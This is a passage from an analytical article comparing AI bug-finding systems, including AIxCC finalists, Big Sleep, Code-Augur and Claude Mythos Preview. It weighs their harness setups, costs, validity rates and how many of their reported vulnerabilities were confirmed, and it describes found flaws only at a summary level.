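| CUPS | FuzzingBrain | Yes, judging by the bugs in its fuzzing code | Unknown |
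| OpenSSL and tidy-html5 | FuzzingBrain | Yes, but faulty | The old harness after repair |
| simdutf | FuzzingBrain | Yes, for a different function | A new one from the system |
| Libraries used by Chrome | FuzzingBrain | Varies | New ones from the system |
| Other projects in the February report | FuzzingBrain | Mostly yes | Mostly existing ones |
| Projects adapted to the OSS-Fuzz format | FuzzingBrain | Unknown | Unknown |
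| Linux kernel and related components | 42-b3yond-6ug | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenLDAP and Mosquitto | 42-b3yond-6ug | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the documented cases clearly started from a repository that lacked a fuzzing build. Most of the successes with known origins used existing harnesses, and the new harnesses were for software that people could already compile and test. In some of the rows marked "unknown", a system may have prepared the project from scratch, but a person could equally have done it in a few hours.

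### Successes without a count of failures

The finds improve on the contest's evidence in that nobody planted these bugs and that maintainers had confirmed 68% of the reports in the latest totals for both Atlantis (17 of 25) and FuzzingBrain (70 of 103). Most of the rest were still awaiting an answer. FuzzingBrain's total apparently excludes rejected reports, because the 70 confirmed and 33 pending ones add up to 103. There were probably few rejections, since the team puts its false-alarm rate below 5%.

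The published results omit the number of projects where a system found nothing. If FuzzingBrain V2 ran on only the 19 projects in its results, at $200 each, its 41 finds cost about $93 apiece. Its published list would be the same if it had run on 100 projects and found nothing in the other 81, but each find would then have cost about $488, and a maintainer who tried it would have roughly a one in five chance of learning about a new flaw.

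The first Atlantis test comes closest to avoiding this problem, since Chin and colleagues describe how they chose the eight projects and gave each the same resources. But they don't list the bugs by project, and all eight already had harnesses.

FuzzingBrain claims to have found bugs in "26 of 26 targeted projects", but the 26 may be only the projects where it found something. In its February timeline, FuzzingBrain also mentions work on igraph, a library for analysing networks, and dbus-broker, which passes messages between Linux programs, but it lists no flaw in either. Its lists are incomplete, so this doesn't prove that those searches failed.

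## Later AI bug finders and the setup they were given

Outside the contest, other groups have built bug finders that don't depend on a harness, because a language model reads the code for possible bugs and then tests whether they are real. Public documentation shows fairly well what people supplied to three of them: Google's Big Sleep, Code-Augur from the National University of Singapore, and Anthropic's work with its Claude models, especially Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Their 2026 results come from models that the finalists did not have, so those results can't show what the finalist systems could have done without harnesses in 2025.

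### How an agent tests a suspicion

A fuzzer relies on a harness to run the code a huge number of times. An agent is a language model that can use tools and act on the results. It starts from a guess about a particular mistake, and a few runs may be enough to test that guess. Often it can run the finished program with a specially made file or command. For a library, it can write a short test that calls the suspect function. It can also add debugging output, or stop the program partway to check whether the suspect code ran.

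Big Sleep's first published find was in the database SQLite. Project Zero (2024) gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, each with the developers' description and the diff, and asked it to look for related mistakes that were still in the code. The team also supplied a build with the developers' debug assertions switched on. The agent began with a modified version of the test that came with one change, but the test needed an extension that the build lacked. The agent then searched the source code for a built-in feature that would exercise the same code, wrote a query that used it, and triggered an assertion.

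The bug was slightly different from the one the agent had been looking for. After the crash, the agent traced the cause to a function that did not allow for −1, a special value SQLite uses in a field that normally holds a column number. In an ordinary build, the function would have written outside its memory, probably in a way an attacker could exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

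OSS-Fuzz had missed this flaw because its SQLite build left out the extension that contains the faulty function. Project Zero then ran the fuzzer AFL on SQLite's command-line program for 150 CPU-hours, with the relevant keywords in the seed corpus, and still did not find it. The agent had found the flaw without a harness, but people had compiled the program with extra checks and chosen where the agent should start. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer written for the target would probably be at least as effective.

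A second SQLite find, from 2025, is harder to assess. Google Cloud credits the find to a combination of Big Sleep and threat intelligence about a flaw that attackers were about to use, so people evidently had a lead. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google refused to share any details of how the combination worked.

### What each system started with

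| Run | Code and build | Harness | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep on SQLite, 2024 | Source code and a debug build | None | Recent changes |
| Big Sleep on V8, 2026 | Source code and presumably a build | None mentioned | New changes, once a day |
| Mythos Preview on open-source software | Source code and a running copy of the project | None | One file per agent, which the model had ranked |
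| Mythos Preview on closed-source software | The compiled program | None | No hint mentioned |
| Code-Augur on known flaws | Source code and an OSS-Fuzz-style build | Supplied | The named harness |
| Code-Augur on current software | Source code and presumably the same kind of build | None supplied | No hint |

Since April 2026, Google has run Big Sleep automatically on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 takes scripts as input, so an agent can test a suspicion by writing a short script. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compares six months of its reports with those of Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made specially for JavaScript engines. The result depends heavily on what one counts:

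| Reports from April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without known duplicates | 45 | 37 |

The last row is the most useful because it comes closest to counting flaws rather than reports. Only about 25% of these vulnerabilities were found by both systems. Groß thinks the true overlap is higher, and separate experiments on older flaws put it closer to 60%. Either way, each system found a good number of flaws the other missed. Groß gives no cost per bug because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

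V8 has a mature testing setup and its own fuzzer, so it is about as well prepared for testing as a project can be. Big Sleep also reviews only new changes, much as the finalists did in delta scans, where they had their largest advantage over a plain fuzzer. The comparison is good evidence that an agent can find flaws that heavy fuzzing misses, but it gives much less evidence about how the agent would do on an old codebase that nobody had compiled for testing.

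### Claude Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader task that Anthropic's researchers gave their model. They put a project's source code and a running copy of it in a container with no internet access, then started Claude Code with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability.

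The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants would get a 1, while one that reads data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Separate agents then worked from different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each agent read code, ran the program to test its ideas, and finished with either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. A final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

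In this setup, the model did most of the slow work that the contest's organisers had done. It chose the targets, judged what an attacker could control, and worked out how to run the suspect code. It did not have to get the project running, and Carlini and colleagues don't explain how much work that took or whether people or a model did it.

The best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that let an attacker take full control of a file server without logging in. Both flaws are in operating-system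 kernels, a kind of software the organisers dropped from the scored final.

Another find shows why fuzzing can miss a flaw even when a harness reaches the code. FFmpeg, a library for processing video, numbers the slices in each frame of a common format. Its decoder used 65,535 to mean "no slice", so in a frame with 65,536 slices it couldn't distinguish a real slice from an empty space and wrote outside its memory. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame. A fuzzer would have to build an otherwise valid frame with that many, and it would be unlikely to keep adding slices because the extra ones would probably not reach any new code. The flaw had been there for 16 years, though Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found other flaws.

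Carlini and colleagues also tried the model on closed-source programs. It reconstructed plausible source code from the compiled program, then searched that code for bugs while checking its suspicions against the compiled program. They report flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, but none were public when they wrote. This may be the furthest any of these systems has gone without help, since the model had neither the original source code nor a build script. But the vendor had already compiled the program, so the model avoided the build problems it would have faced with a bare repository.

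### Code-Augur

Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *CODE-AUGUR* that when an agent decides code is safe, nobody normally checks the assumptions behind that decision. Their system, Code-Augur, writes those assumptions into the source code as assertions, which a fuzzer then tries to break.

For example, gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, stores satellites in a list with room for 184. Code-Augur recorded as an assertion the assumption that the number of visible satellites never exceeds that limit. Several parts of gpsd copied the number straight from incoming data, so the fuzzer could break the assertion with a packet that gave a higher number. Breaking the assertion is easier than causing a crash, because the number may be wrong long before any code uses it to read the list. A broken assertion can also mean that the assumption was wrong. One real receiver reported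 up to 230 satellites, and gpsd's developers enlarged the list.

Luo and colleagues first tested Code-Augur on 39 planted flaws from AIxCC, 14 of them from the semifinal's Nginx challenge. They supplied a harness for each and allowed four hours, 12 processor cores and up to $100 of language-model use per challenge. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Code-Augur found 33 of the flaws, Claude Code found 32, and Team Atlanta's Atlantis found 25. Across this test and a second one, Claude Code's cost averaged about $16 per audit, compared with $45 for Code-Augur and $74 for Atlantis.

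A general coding agent therefore did better than the contest's winning system with the same model. The comparison may be unfair to Atlantis, which Team Atlanta designed for a large cloud rather than 12 cores. It also doesn't show how well the three systems would work without a harness, since all of them had one. But Code-Augur's finds suggest that the harness had become less important. Of its 59 finds in this test, including 26 that were not among the planted flaws, 29 came from reading the code, 21 from broken assertions and only nine from ordinary fuzzing crashes.

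The researchers then ran Code-Augur on current open-source software, this time without naming a harness or an entry point. They also accepted flaws that cause no crash. The rest of the setup stayed the same, so the projects presumably still came with a working build. If Code-Augur needed a harness for its fuzzer, it had to adapt one from the project or write its own.

It found 22 previously unknown flaws in seven projects. The researchers checked each one by hand, and maintainers had fixed or confirmed 16.

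| Project | What it does | Flaws | Fixed or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpsd | Reads GPS receivers | 11 | 10 |
| zlib | Compresses data | 2 | 0 |
| lightway | Carries VPN traffic | 3 | 3 |
| chisel | Tunnels network traffic | 2 | 2 |
| Ghost | Publishes websites | 2 | 0 |
| rack | Connects Ruby web applications to servers | 1 | 1 |
| ntpd-rs | Keeps computer clocks accurate | 1 | 0 |

The first two projects were already in OSS-Fuzz. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the other five had any fuzzing setup. The nine flaws in those five are more relevant here, and none is a memory error. The paper gives few severity ratings, though the lightway flaws earned $1,400 in bug bounties. Its cost figures cover only the tests on known flaws. In one extra trial, Code-Augur used the cheaper model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL for $1.39. Mythos Preview had already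 reported that flaw, so the researchers knew there was something to find.

### Flaws that never cause a crash

One of the chisel flaws is a logic error. chisel lets an administrator restrict which network addresses each user may reach, but after the initial connection it didn't check the address a user asked for, so a user could get around the restriction. This caused no invalid memory access, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed it, however good its harness.

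Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws found with Claude models includes many more of this kind. The published ones include several that would not have scored in the final. One lets an attacker become an administrator of the chat system Rocket.Chat without logging in, and another is a permissions error in Gitea, which hosts source code. Others let an attacker forge certificates that wolfSSL would accept, or insert database commands into DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health data.

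A supplied harness would hardly have helped with such flaws, so they are better evidence of independent discovery than another memory error in a well-fuzzed library. Anthropic doesn't record which projects had a fuzzing setup, but web applications like Rocket.Chat seem less likely to have had one than the libraries on the list.

Logic errors are also harder to confirm. AddressSanitizer can confirm a memory error with near certainty, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false alarms in FFmpeg. When a flaw causes no crash, someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do. Luo and colleagues did this by reading the code themselves, which is feasible for 22 flaws but not for thousands.

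### How many of the finds are real

Anthropic's dashboard gives these totals for 2 November 2026, covering all of its models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious ones first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Another 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check.

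Severity ratings hold up less well in review than the findings themselves. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% valid but agreed that only 62%, or 1,094, were high or critical. That is still many times more than all the real bugs from the AIxCC final. The update also says that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. These fixes are particularly strong evidence because Mozilla made them in its own code.

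Critics have mostly objected that outsiders could check so little. When Anthropic announced more than 500 vulnerabilities in early 2026, it named three. Malcolm (2026), in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, noted that the three appeared to have no CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for flaws, and that two were apparently not in any released version. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the newer finds had been patched and that the company was asking people to trust it.

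Anthropic has since answered part of this. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later confirm that the details have not changed. It releases those details once maintainers have had time to respond. By November it had published dozens of CVE records. Only 12% of the reported flaws have a patch so far. Anthropic blames this partly on overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. That is plausible given the number of reports, but maintainers may also have left some bugs unpatched because they didn't think they were worth fixing.

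VulnCheck, a security company, questions the high rate of valid findings because Anthropic's ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. Both can be true, since Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real bug as valid. VulnCheck's more worrying example is curl, where three of the five findings Mythos Preview reported were false, one was a bug with no security importance, and one was a vulnerability. Five reports from one heavily tested project are too few to outweigh thousands of others, but curl's developers know their own code better than an outside reviewer does.

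Published reports of failed searches are as scarce for these later systems as for the finalists' systems. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by May and had reported flaws in 680 by November, but it doesn't say how many other projects it searched without finding any. Luo and colleagues name the seven projects where Code-Augur found bugs but don't say how many they tried.

One of Anthropic's internal tests gives the clearest count of failures. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz. It produced a basic crash or something slightly worse in 595 cases, and took complete control of the program in ten. More than 90% of the runs therefore produced no crash, even though people had already prepared the projects for fuzzing.
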